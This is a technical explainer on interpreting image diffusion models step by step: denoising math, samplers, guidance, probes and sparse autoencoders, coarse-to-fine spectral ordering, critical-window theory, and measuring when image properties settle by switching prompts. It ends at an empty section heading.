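# Interpreting image diffusion models step by step through denoising

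## What happens in each denoising step

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and many other text-to-image systems work this way. In each denoising step, a neural network takes in the current noisy image, and a short formula uses its output to compute a slightly less noisy one. In most systems, the network's weights are the same at every step. An ordinary model needs up to about fifty steps to finish an image, but developers can distil it, which means training a copy that reaches a similar result in one or a few steps.

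Interpretability research studies what a trained network represents in its activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, and whether those representations cause the output. For an image classifier, a researcher can ask what a layer represents for a given picture and expect one answer. For a diffusion model, there is one answer per step. The same layer processes pure noise at the start of a generation and a nearly finished picture at the end, so any claim about the layer has to specify the step.

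### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins with finished images and spoils them. Let x_0 be a clean image, written out as a long list of numbers, and let ε be a list of the same length drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noisy version at timestep t is

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

The designers fix the coefficients a_t and s_t in advance. Towards the noisy end a_t falls to about 0 and s_t rises to about 1. The timestep t is the number that tells the network how noisy its input is. Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, describe the usual training loop: draw an image, a timestep and some noise, mix them by the formula, and adjust the weights θ to reduce the squared error of the network's guess at the noise,

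‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

Each training example concerns a single noise level. The loop never runs a whole generation.

A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Writing ε̂ for the network's output and rearranging the mixing formula gives the predicted clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t ε̂) / a_t

Squared error is smallest, on average, when the guess is the mean of the possible answers, so an ideal network's x̂_0 is the average of all clean images that could lie behind x_t, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. When x_t is nearly all noise, almost any image could lie behind it, and the average is a blur. The average sharpens as the noise decreases. Even when the output is blurred, the network may contain more specific information, which is one reason to examine activations as well as outputs.

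To generate, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A common deterministic rule, DDIM, moves from timestep t to a less noisy timestep u by

x_u = a_u x̂_0 + s_u ε̂

Each step mixes a smaller amount of the estimated noise back into the predicted clean image. Suppose one value in the noisy image is 1.0, with a_t = 0.6 and s_t = 0.8, and the network estimates its noise as 0.5. The predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.0. If the coefficients at the next timestep are 0.8 and 0.6, the updated value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

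*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a family of samplers for a single trained network. DDIM is the deterministic member, and the others replace part of the estimated noise with fresh random noise at every step. With DDIM, the starting noise, prompt and settings determine the final image, so a researcher can repeat a generation with one thing changed and attribute any difference to that change. To do the same with a random sampler, the researcher must also store and reuse every random draw.

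Many newer models use flow matching, a close variant. It sets a_t = 1 − t and s_t = t, with t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), and trains the network to predict the velocity v = ε − x_0 instead of the noise. A step is then

x_u = x_t + (u − t) v̂

where v̂ is the network's output, and the predicted clean image is x_t − t v̂. Substituting one into the other gives the DDIM rule again with the new coefficients. Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, conclude that the two frameworks specify the same generative model and differ in noise schedule and in how training weights the noise levels. A method that needs only noisy pictures, activations and predicted clean images therefore carries over from one to the other. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow matching model.

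### Latents and guidance

Most image generators denoise a smaller array called the latent instead of the image's pixels. During training, a separate network, an autoencoder, uses its encoder to compress each image into a latent. At the end of generation, its decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. A 1024 × 1024 colour image has about 3.1 million numbers, while the latent in an example from Holderrieth and Erives has 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288. From here on, x_t stands for the noisy latent.

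The prompt c enters as a further input to the network. Simply supplying it tends to give images that match the text poorly, so samplers exaggerate its effect. In each step the network processes the same noisy latent with the prompt and with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler combines the two outputs:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

This is called classifier-free guidance, or guidance for short. At w = 1, the formula returns the plain prompted output. Stable Diffusion 3 uses values between 2 and 5, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.5 with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Above 1, the method is a heuristic used mainly because it works, and a predicted clean image computed from the guided output is no longer an average of plausible images.

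Guidance also doubles the activations, since every layer computes one set with the prompt and one without. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded both sets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but focused on the prompted one, because they hypothesized that the text's direct influence makes it easier to interpret. Yeung and colleagues also used the prompted set. The prompted activations don't cover everything that shapes the image, because the guidance formula also uses the unprompted output at every step.

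### The two kinds of network

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use a U-Net. Its first half is a series of blocks that shrink the height and width of the array while adding channels, the separate numbers held at each position. After the narrowest point, called the bottleneck, the second half expands the array back to its original size. Skip connections carry activations from blocks in the first half to blocks of matching size in the second. These routes bypass the bottleneck, so a researcher who alters it leaves them unchanged.

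Text enters a U-Net through cross-attention layers. At each image position, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. It then adds a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors to that position, with the largest weights on the best matches. Like most parts of these networks, a cross-attention block adds something to its input and passes the sum on. The added part, output minus input, is the block update. Tinaz and colleagues and Yeung and colleagues both analyse block updates, which separate a block's contribution from the input it passes on.

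Newer systems mostly use a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same structure, at constant resolution and with no bottleneck. Some versions take in the prompt by cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image each have their own stream of vectors, and joint attention lets each stream draw on the other. The text vectors inside the model therefore depend on the noisy latent and change from step to step, unlike the encoded prompt in a U-Net, which stays fixed for the whole generation.

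Both kinds of network receive the timestep as a vector of sines and cosines at many frequencies. In a typical diffusion transformer, a small sub-network turns this vector into scale and shift values, which every block applies to its normalised activations, and into gates that scale each block's updates. The same latent therefore produces different activations at different timesteps, even though the weights stay the same.

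### What passes from one step to the next

When a step ends, a standard sampler keeps the new noisy latent and discards every activation. The next step computes new activations from that latent, the timestep and the prompt. In *Perspectives on diffusion*, Dieleman compares the process to a recurrent neural network, a network that repeatedly updates a stored state, and points out that the only stored state here is the latent. Over all the steps, the computation can be thousands of layers deep (the number of layers times the number of steps), but only a single latent passes from each step to the next.

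This makes the model much easier to study than a depth of thousands of layers suggests, because a researcher can treat each step as an ordinary network with three inputs. A change to an activation at one step can affect later steps only through the latent, where the researcher can measure it. Yeung and colleagues observe that activations at neighbouring steps are very similar, but the network recomputes them from similar inputs rather than storing them.

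There are exceptions to the rule that every step uses the same weights and receives only the latent from the step before. Models with self-conditioning also pass some extra state from step to step. Stable Diffusion XL has an optional refiner, a separate network for part of the noise range, so using it changes the weights partway through. Multistep samplers store the network's last few outputs and extrapolate from them to take larger steps, which Lai and colleagues describe as fitting a curve through past predictions. These samplers store outputs rather than hidden activations, but a change at one step can still affect later steps through the stored predictions as well as through the latent.

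### Probes, feature dictionaries and interventions

Researchers use three main tools to study these activations, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. Below, h is one activation vector, meaning the numbers that one layer computes at one image position in one step.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from h. The simplest probe is linear, ŷ = p · h + q, where p and q are learned weights. If ŷ predicts, on images outside the probe's training set, whether the finished picture shows a dog at that position, then that layer contains information about the dog at that step. The rest of the network may not use this information, however. A linear probe may also fail when the information is present, because a linear formula can be too simple to extract it.

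A probe needs a property named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The version that Tinaz and colleagues use first encodes h as a list of strengths z and then rebuilds the activation from it:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make ĥ close to h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength on the input. The dictionary has many more entries than h has dimensions because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

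An SAE breaks an activation into recurring parts, called features. Researchers label each feature after training by checking which images or regions activate it. The description is incomplete because the reconstruction ĥ never matches the activation h exactly, and training favors features that help reconstruction whether or not they matter to the image. A single activation vector has no time dimension, so applying an SAE to a whole generation also requires choosing how to treat the denoising steps.

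Neither tool establishes cause. For that a researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change to a prompt, an activation or a feature during generation, and compares the resulting image with the one that the same starting noise gives without the change. A typical intervention on a feature with direction f is

h′ = h + β f

where the researcher chooses the strength β, the layer, the positions and the steps. If adding the "dog" direction reliably produces a dog, that direction can cause one. It does not follow that the network relies on the same direction when it draws a dog unaided, and a large β can push activations far outside the range they normally occupy.

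### How much there is to look at, and when

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one update of the cross-attention block at the bottleneck covers a grid of 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 channels each, or 81,920 numbers. The images are 512 pixels square, so each position corresponds to a patch of 64 × 64 pixels. Fifty steps produce 4,096,000 numbers, about five times as many as the pixel values of the finished image, counting only one layer and the prompted half of guidance. Recording that layer at every step for the 50,000 training images used by Yeung and colleagues would mean storing about 205 billion numbers. They kept six of the fifty steps, which reduces the total to about 25 billion. Nearly every study in this area similarly records only some layers or steps, and its findings apply directly only to those.

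Comparing studies also requires a common time scale. Dieleman warns that time runs in the opposite direction in some papers, particularly those on flow matching. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses both directions at once. During generation, t falls from 1 to 0 while the index on the images rises, so x_0 is the starting noise, whereas above it is the clean image. The following sections convert every time to progress, from 0% at pure noise to 100% at the finished image.

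| Source | Pure noise | Finished image | Progress in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | t = 1 | t = 0 | 100 × (1 − t) |
| Holderrieth and Erives | t = 0 | t = 1 | 100 × t |
| Yeung and colleagues | timestep 981 | timestep 1 | about (1000 − timestep) / 10 |
| McAllister and colleagues | image x_0 | image x_T | 100 × i / T for image x_i |

The first three conversions assume evenly spaced steps. On this scale, the six steps that Yeung and colleagues kept are at roughly 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Progress measures position in a generation, not the amount of noise left. Two models with different noise schedules can both be at 50% while one latent is much noisier than the other, so a gap of a few points between models may reflect their schedules rather than how they form images.

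## Why images form from coarse to fine, and when they need not

In most image generators, overall colour and large shapes appear in the early denoising steps and fine texture in the late ones. Much of this order comes from the statistics of photographs and the type of noise that designers add to them, so it would appear with any network that denoises well. When texture features become active late in a generation, an interpreter needs to know how much of that timing comes from the noise before attributing it to the network.

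### Image power and noise power

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a spatial frequency f, the number of light-dark cycles it completes across a given width. Low frequencies carry large shapes and smooth shading, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. The power at f is the average squared strength of the waves at that frequency. In photographs it falls steeply as f rises, roughly as

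S(f) = C / f^α

with α near 2. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, averaged the spectra of a set of everyday photographs and fitted α = 2.454. The excess over 2 probably comes from man-made objects, which have smooth surfaces and little fine detail.

Gaussian noise, by contrast, has the same expected power at every frequency, which we can set to 1. The Fourier transform acts separately on the two parts of x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε, and multiplying a signal by a number multiplies its power by the square of that number. At frequency f, the noisy image therefore contains image power a_t² S(f) and noise power s_t². With α = 2, the image part is the larger one when

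a_t² C / f² > s_t², that is, when f < √C · a_t / s_t

The right-hand side is a cutoff frequency. It rises in proportion to a_t/s_t during generation, so a tenfold rise in a_t/s_t reveals detail ten times finer, or about 6.5 times finer with Dieleman's fitted exponent. In flow matching, a_t/s_t equals p/(1 − p), where p is progress as a fraction. The ratio is 0.1 at 9% progress, 1 at 50% and 10 at 91%.

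The cutoff is gradual. Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026), in *CSFlow*, derive the share of the power at each frequency that comes from the image:

r(f, t) = a_t² S(f) / (a_t² S(f) + s_t²)

With α = 2, this share is 90% at a third of the cutoff frequency, 50% at the cutoff and 10% at three times the cutoff. So at any step, a ninefold range of frequencies is partly formed. This share also explains the blur in the predicted clean image. If images were Gaussian random fields, meaning their waves had independent, normally distributed strengths, the ideal prediction would be x_t / a_t with each frequency multiplied by r.

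Dieleman describes generation as approximate autoregression in frequency, in which the network in effect predicts the next higher frequencies from the lower ones already present, as a language model predicts the next word from the earlier ones. This holds only on average over many images, since the spectrum of a single photograph is never a perfect power law. The low-to-high order also fails for sound. The average spectrum of Dieleman's speech and music clips peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz, so the frequencies near that peak emerge from the noise before both lower and higher ones. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the directions along which the data vary most emerge first, and in photographs these are the low frequencies.

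In a latent model, the rule applies to a latent produced by a learned encoder. Positions and frequencies in the latent need not correspond to those in the picture. Galinska and colleagues conclude that the link between denoising time and image frequency is not well defined in such models, and they tested their method only on generators that work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion and FLUX use latents, so a cutoff calculated from photographs does not apply to them.

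### Noising all frequencies alike

If the order comes from the noise, different noise should remove it. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested this with a process called EqualSNR. They gave the noise its own spectrum N(f), which makes the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency

a_t² S(f) / (s_t² N(f))

Setting N(f) proportional to S(f) makes the signal-to-noise ratio the same at every frequency, so adding noise destroys coarse and fine structure at the same rate. A network trained to reverse this process generates all frequencies together.

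They trained small U-Nets without prompts on three sets of images and compared EqualSNR with standard noise. Since the amount of noise at each timestep also affects quality, they ran the comparison on two noise schedules. Within each schedule, both processes had the same average signal-to-noise ratio at every timestep. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. All runs used 1,000 steps.

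| Training images | Schedule 1: standard noise | Schedule 1: EqualSNR | Schedule 2: standard noise | Schedule 2: EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 32 × 32 pixels | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| LSUN churches, 128 × 128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues describe EqualSNR and standard noise as on par overall. EqualSNR's best score is slightly better on CIFAR10 and the churches and clearly worse on faces. EqualSNR also needed fewer steps on the churches, where it scored 19.42 with 50 steps on the first schedule, against 29.36 for standard noise.

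The largest difference was in fine detail. They described the highest 5% of frequencies in each image with two numbers and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to tell generated images from real ones. It was right 62.4% of the time with standard noise and 51.6% with EqualSNR, where guessing gives 50%. They argue that standard noise destroys high frequencies within very few timesteps. A random sampler draws each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution, which is accurate only if the noising step was small relative to the signal. Under standard noise, the steps are too large for high frequencies, and the errors accumulate.

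The coarse-to-fine order is therefore a design choice, at least in unprompted models of this size. Falck and colleagues define a process that reverses it, FlippedSNR, although their main experiments concern EqualSNR. Standard noise hides the texture until late in the run, which explains the usual order without assuming that the network plans the composition before the texture.

### Fine detail is different from meaning

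Frequency is a poor guide to an image's content. Galinska and colleagues used their formula to find which frequencies each step adds, then concentrated the steps on the frequencies the human eye is most sensitive to. In one model, the FID fell from 1.81 to 1.59. In a separate study of a text-to-image model, viewers preferred the new images in 65% of 393 comparisons. But large errors such as missing legs remained about as common. Whether an animal has four legs depends on how its parts fit together, which a power spectrum does not describe.

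Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied image content with forward-backward experiments. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, added enough noise to return it to a chosen point in the generation process, and ran the rest of the process with fresh random noise. Their generator was trained without class labels, so only the noisy image indicated what the picture should show. For 10,000 photographs, they passed the original and new images through a separate classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. A classifier's early layers respond to local features such as edges and patterns, and its final outputs give the class.

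When Sclocchi and colleagues restarted late in the generation, only local details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. When they restarted near 50% progress, the similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply, which indicates a change of class. The early layers changed gradually throughout, and they matched best for restarts before the transition. A leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues point out that these results contradict earlier reports that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

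They explain the abrupt change with artificial data built by a tree of rules. A rule replaces the class, at the top of the tree, with two symbols. Further rules replace each of these with two more, and after ten levels there are 1,024 visible symbols. Each level has an alphabet of 32 symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of 8 pairs, so only 256 of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 conceivable pairs, or a quarter, are legal.

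Suppose that noise leaves an ideal observer with probability p for the correct symbol at each position on one level. Averaged over the random rules, the probability for the correct symbol one level up is about

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p²)/4)

plus a small correction for wrong pairs that happen to stand for the right symbol. With the correction included, the tipping point is p = 0.29. Starting at the bottom with p = 0.35, ten applications of the formula give a 97% probability for the correct class. Starting with p = 0.25, they give 3%, which is chance among 32 classes. Above the tipping point, the legal pairs allow neighbouring symbols to correct each other's errors at every level, and below it the errors spread upwards. The probabilities for the visible symbols themselves change smoothly with the noise. Just past the transition, many original symbols survive and become part of an item of another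 class, like the leopard's spots on the butterfly.

The transition requires restrictive rules. In a deep tree, the number of symbols per rule times the fraction of legal combinations must be below 1. Here the product is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. If it were above 1, even slight noise would make the class unrecoverable.

A sudden change of class could still be a side effect of the spectrum, so Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, looked for a more specific sign of hierarchy. In the tree model, a change high in the tree alters a whole block of visible symbols, so the blocks that change together should be largest at the class transition. They divided 344 ImageNet photographs into 7 × 7 patches, generated 128 new versions of each photograph at every noise level, and measured whether different patches changed together. The blocks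 were largest for restarts at 30 to 40% progress, where the class transition also occurred in this experiment.

They repeated the analysis for Gaussian random fields with a power-law spectrum, which have the same kind of coarse-to-fine order as photographs but no objects or parts. The blocks kept growing until the noise was complete, instead of peaking at an intermediate noise level. The spectrum alone therefore does not produce the peak seen in photographs. The match with the tree model is only qualitative, and other structures might produce a similar peak. But the comparison does show that the timing of image frequencies and the timing of content need separate explanations.

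### The smallest example of a decision

A critical window is a short stretch of steps in which a property of the final image is decided. The simplest case has data with only two values, μ and −μ, equally common. If the true value is μ, then x_t = a_t μ + s_t ε, and by Bayes' rule the log-odds in favour of μ are

log [P(μ | x_t) / P(−μ | x_t)] = 2 a_t μ x_t / s_t²

Substituting the typical value x_t = a_t μ gives 2a_t²μ²/s_t², which depends only on the ratio a_t μ/s_t, the size of the signal relative to the noise.

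| a_t μ / s_t | Typical log-odds | Probability of the correct cluster | Predicted clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 54% | 0.09 μ |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 μ |
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 μ |

The probability goes from nearly even to nearly certain while the ratio grows less than sevenfold. The squares in the formula make the change this steep. The last column is the average of μ and −μ weighted by their probabilities. It starts near zero, a value that never occurs in the data, and ends at μ.

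For images, μ becomes a list of numbers and is replaced by its length ‖μ‖ (the square root of the sum of squares), so small differences spread over many numbers add up. Suppose that two groups of latents, each with 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, differ by a faint tint of ±0.1 in every number, which makes ‖μ‖ about 11. If two other groups differ by ±1 in just 48 numbers, which might hold a small object, ‖μ‖ is about 7. In flow matching, the ratio a_t‖μ‖/s_t reaches 1 at 8% progress for the tint and 13% for the object, so the tint comes first even though each number affected by the object differs ten times as much. In this theory, a decision comes early when the groups of latents are far apart, whether or not a viewer would consider it important.

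### Speciation and collapse

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extend this reasoning to real sets of images with two distinct classes. They measure noise by a time t for which a_t = e^(−t) and s_t² = 1 − e^(−2t). Let Λ be the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most, which they assume is the direction that separates the classes. Speciation, the point at which a run commits to one class, occurs at the time t_S given by

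Λ e^(−2t_S) = 1, or t_S = ½ log Λ

This condition again compares image power with noise power, now along a single direction. When Λ is large, s_t is close to 1 at this point, so the condition means that a_t²Λ equals the noise variance. In the two-cluster example, Λ = μ², so speciation occurs when a_t μ/s_t = 1.

To test the formula, they stopped a run partway, made two copies, and finished each with independent random noise. Copies made early in generation end in the same class half the time, and those made late always do. In theory, copies made at t_S agree about 77.5% of the time, which is below the 88% in the table because x_t varies from run to run and sometimes points to the wrong cluster. They trained U-Nets on five sets of images, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet, and used a classifier to judge the results. When they plotted agreement against time divided by the predicted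 t_S, the five curves nearly coincided.

| Images | Numbers per image | Λ | t_S | Approximate progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 67% |
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 55% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 50% |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 47% |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 36% |

The last column follows from their noise schedule, which covers a total time of 5.05 at a linearly rising rate, so progress is about 1 − √(t/5.05). In the two ImageNet rows, doubling the width and height gives four times as many numbers and about four times the Λ, and the class decision moves from 67% to 50% progress. A time measured on a small model therefore does not transfer to a larger one, even for the same classes.

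Biroli and colleagues also identify a later transition, collapse, at which a run commits to one particular training image. It occurs in a network that has learned the exact denoising function for a finite training set, since for such a network the training images are the only possible outcomes. They imagine a ball of noisy versions around each training image. With little noise the balls are separate, and a noisy image clearly belongs to one of them. With more noise the balls grow until they cover the whole region of plausible noisy images. In general, t_C is the time at which two entropies are equal, that of the noisy images from the true distribution and that of n separate balls:

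H(t_C) = (log n)/d + ½ + ½ log(2π s²)

Here n is the number of training images, d the number of values in each, H the entropy per value, and s² the noise variance at t_C. For two Gaussian clusters, each with variance σ² in every direction, this gives

t_C = ½ log(1 + σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

Because of the exponent 2/d, adding data delays collapse very little. With σ = 1 and d = 3,072, delaying it to t = 0.1, or about 86% progress on the schedule above, would take around 10^1139 images. Real generators avoid collapse because they learn a smoother function than the exact one. To observe collapse at all, Biroli and colleagues had to reduce the training sets to 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet. An auditor therefore cannot use the formula to determine whether a particular generator has memorised an image, and would need to test for that directly.

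### What mathematicians have proved about critical windows

The speciation formula comes from statistical physics and is exact only in the limit of very many dimensions. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove bounds for finite dimensions and more than two groups. They treat the data as a mixture of groups and analyse a forward-backward experiment, which adds noise to images from one group up to time t and then denoises them with the full model. If the images show brown cats, the results are still brown cats after a little noise and can be anything after a great deal. For some range of t in between, they should be cats of every colour.

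Li and Chen define that range using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The range starts when the distributions of noisy brown cats and noisy cats in general are within a small distance ε. It ends when some sub-population of cats overlaps enough with something that is not a cat that their distance falls below 1 − ε²/2. Anywhere in this range, the output distribution is close to that of all cats, provided every sub-population is strongly log-concave, meaning it has a single peak and tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's.

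For Gaussian sub-populations, the start of the range depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between the centre of a brown-cat group and the centre of any cat group. The end depends on the logarithm of the smallest distance from a cat group to any other group. The range exists if cats are sufficiently closer to one another than to everything else. Otherwise it can be empty, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. Where groups nest inside larger groups, Li and Chen prove that a run passes through a sequence of such choices, first between widely separated groups and then between closer ones. This is a second kind of coarse-to-fine order, based on distances between groups of images rather than on frequency.

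Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, remove the condition on the shape of the sub-populations. Their theorem covers any generator that reverses a step-by-step loss of information, including language models. If the noise has made brown cats indistinguishable from cats to within ε, while cats as a whole remain at distance at least 1 − ε² from everything else, then the output differs from the distribution of all cats by at most

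ε (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the share of the data that are not cats divided by the share that are. The proof has two steps. Noisy brown cats and noisy cats are nearly the same input, so the same denoising process gives nearly the same outputs. And because noisy cats still look different from everything else, the full model almost always turns them back into cats.

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it is weaker for rarer categories, which are often the ones auditors care about most. With ε = 0.05 and a category that makes up half the data, the bound is 0.09. For a category that makes up 1% of the data, W is 99 and the bound is 3.6, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.07 for that category requires ε = 0.001, a much stricter condition on the separation.

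The windows are also wider than their name suggests. For two Gaussian clusters centred at ±μ, with variance 1 in every direction, Li and colleagues place the window around t = ln ‖μ‖, with a width that does not depend on the dimension. At ε = 0.1 their formula gives a width of about 4.4, while the entire noising process of Biroli and colleagues lasts 5.05. The formula overestimates the width somewhat. Calculating the total variation distances directly gives 2.3, which corresponds to a_t‖μ‖/s_t rising from 0.25 to 2.6. The window is short in practice only when the groups are widely separated. For two points at ±μ in flow matching, the same rise happens between 20% and 72% of the way through a run if ‖μ‖ is 1, and between 0.3% and 2.5% if ‖μ‖ is 100.

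### What an interpreter can use

The theory implies that, with a random sampler, no probe on a step's activations can predict the outcome better than the best possible prediction from that step's noisy latent, timestep and prompt. In the two-cluster example, the best guess is the sign of x_t, which is right 62% of the time when a_t μ/s_t is 0.3, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. A probe that performs at chance before the window does not show that the network ignores the property, because the information may not exist yet.

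A deterministic sampler such as DDIM removes this limit because the noisy latent determines the final image. In the two-cluster example with small steps, a deterministic run never changes sign, so a probe that reads the sign of the starting noise is always right. For real images, though, the link between starting noise and outcome may be too complicated for a probe to find. An early probe result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which sampler produced the images.

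Critical windows also suggest when to intervene. Before speciation, later random noise can undo a small push towards one class. During the window, a small push can change the result. Afterwards, the force towards the chosen class grows, so changing the class takes a much larger push. These predictions are about the noisy latent. The theorems do not cover layers or features, so they cannot identify which part of the network computes the decision.

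Text-to-image models depart from the assumptions in several ways. For example, a prompt for a dog settles the class before the first step, leaving breed, pose and background to be decided. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, analyse a simplified mathematical version of this, in which one signal influences the generation of another. A strong influence shifts the speciation time and can remove the branching in directions where the condition and the target agree. They also find that different aspects of two linked signals are settled at different times, so a prompted model may have no single point at which the image is decided.

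The theorems also require each step to reverse the noising process correctly, which a sampler generally does not do when it uses guidance to exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Li and colleagues allow for an imperfectly trained network by applying their theorem to the distribution the sampler produces, but they still assume that every step draws from the exact probabilities for that distribution. Many properties, such as the direction of the light or the angle of a head, also vary continuously and do not divide the data into separate groups.

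Finally, Li and Chen assume continuous time, whereas real samplers take discrete steps, often fifty or fewer in text-to-image systems. With fifty equal steps, a window that covers 2% of a generation is one step long. A distilled single-step model determines the whole image in one run of the network, so any order in which features form has to be found across its layers.

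## How to measure when a property of the image is settled

Researchers can measure when Stable Diffusion XL settles a property such as a person's age by changing the prompt partway through a generation and checking whether the finished image follows the new prompt. This doesn't require access to activations. The theory of critical windows doesn't predict when such a property is settled.

In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) demonstrated an early version of this prompt switch with a single pair of prompts. When the second prompt replaced the first for the last 7% of denoising, the image did not visibly change. When they switched with 30% left, the image mixed the two prompts, and with 60% left, the second prompt overrode the first. To compare when different properties settle, a researcher has to repeat the switch over many prompts, steps and starting noises.

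### Switching the prompt

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turn the switch into a measurement. They start with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and a concept prompt that adds one property, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". The model uses the base prompt up to a chosen step and the concept prompt from there to the end. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words, then judges whether the person in the finished image is old. They repeat this for every step and for 100 seeds (a seed fixes the starting noise). The success rate for a switch at progress p is

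C(p) = (seeds whose image shows the property) / (all seeds)

This insertion curve is high for early switches and falls as the switch comes later. Its 50% crossing is the latest progress at which C(p) is still at least 50%, and its 70% crossing is the same for 70%. The closer together the two crossings are, the more abruptly the property settles. Sammani and colleagues measure time from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the percentages below are 1 minus their values.

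All runs with the same seed are identical until the switch, so storing the base run's latents saves nearly half the denoising steps. A 50-step model then needs 1,325 steps per seed instead of 2,550. Yeung and colleagues also switch prompts at a known step to test a feature dictionary, and a later section describes that test.

### From counts to a crossing point

Suppose that the property is "wearing glasses", and that 100 seeds give the following invented counts. The last column is the 95% Wilson interval, which Sammani and colleagues also use:

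[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed success rate, n = 100 and z = 1.96.

| Progress at the switch | Images with glasses, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78 | 69–85% |
| 44% | 69 | 59–77% |
| 48% | 58 | 48–67% |
| 52% | 47 | 38–57% |
| 56% | 35 | 26–45% |
| 60% | 24 | 17–33% |

By the definition above, the 50% crossing is at 48% progress, the last tested step with at least 50 successes. Linear interpolation between the counts at 48% and 52% gives a finer estimate of 48 + 4 × (58 − 50)/(58 − 47) = 50.9%. The same method gives 43.6% for the 70% crossing. To estimate the uncertainty, we can interpolate between the ends of the intervals in the same way. The lower ends cross 50% at about 47% progress and the upper ends at about 54%, so it would be reasonable to report 51%, with a range of 47 to 54%.

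The rows are not independent, because the same 100 seeds produce all of them. If each seed has one last step at which the switch still works, the 50% crossing is the median of those last steps. A researcher can estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole seeds and recomputing the crossing each time.

Neither calculation accounts for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge misses one pair of glasses in five and never reports glasses that aren't there. A recorded rate of 40% then means a true rate of 50%, and a recorded 56% means a true 70%. Correcting for this moves the 50% crossing from 51% to 54% progress, and the 70% crossing from 44% to 49%. In this example the judge's error matters about as much as the sampling error, and adding seeds doesn't reduce it.

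### The full experiment

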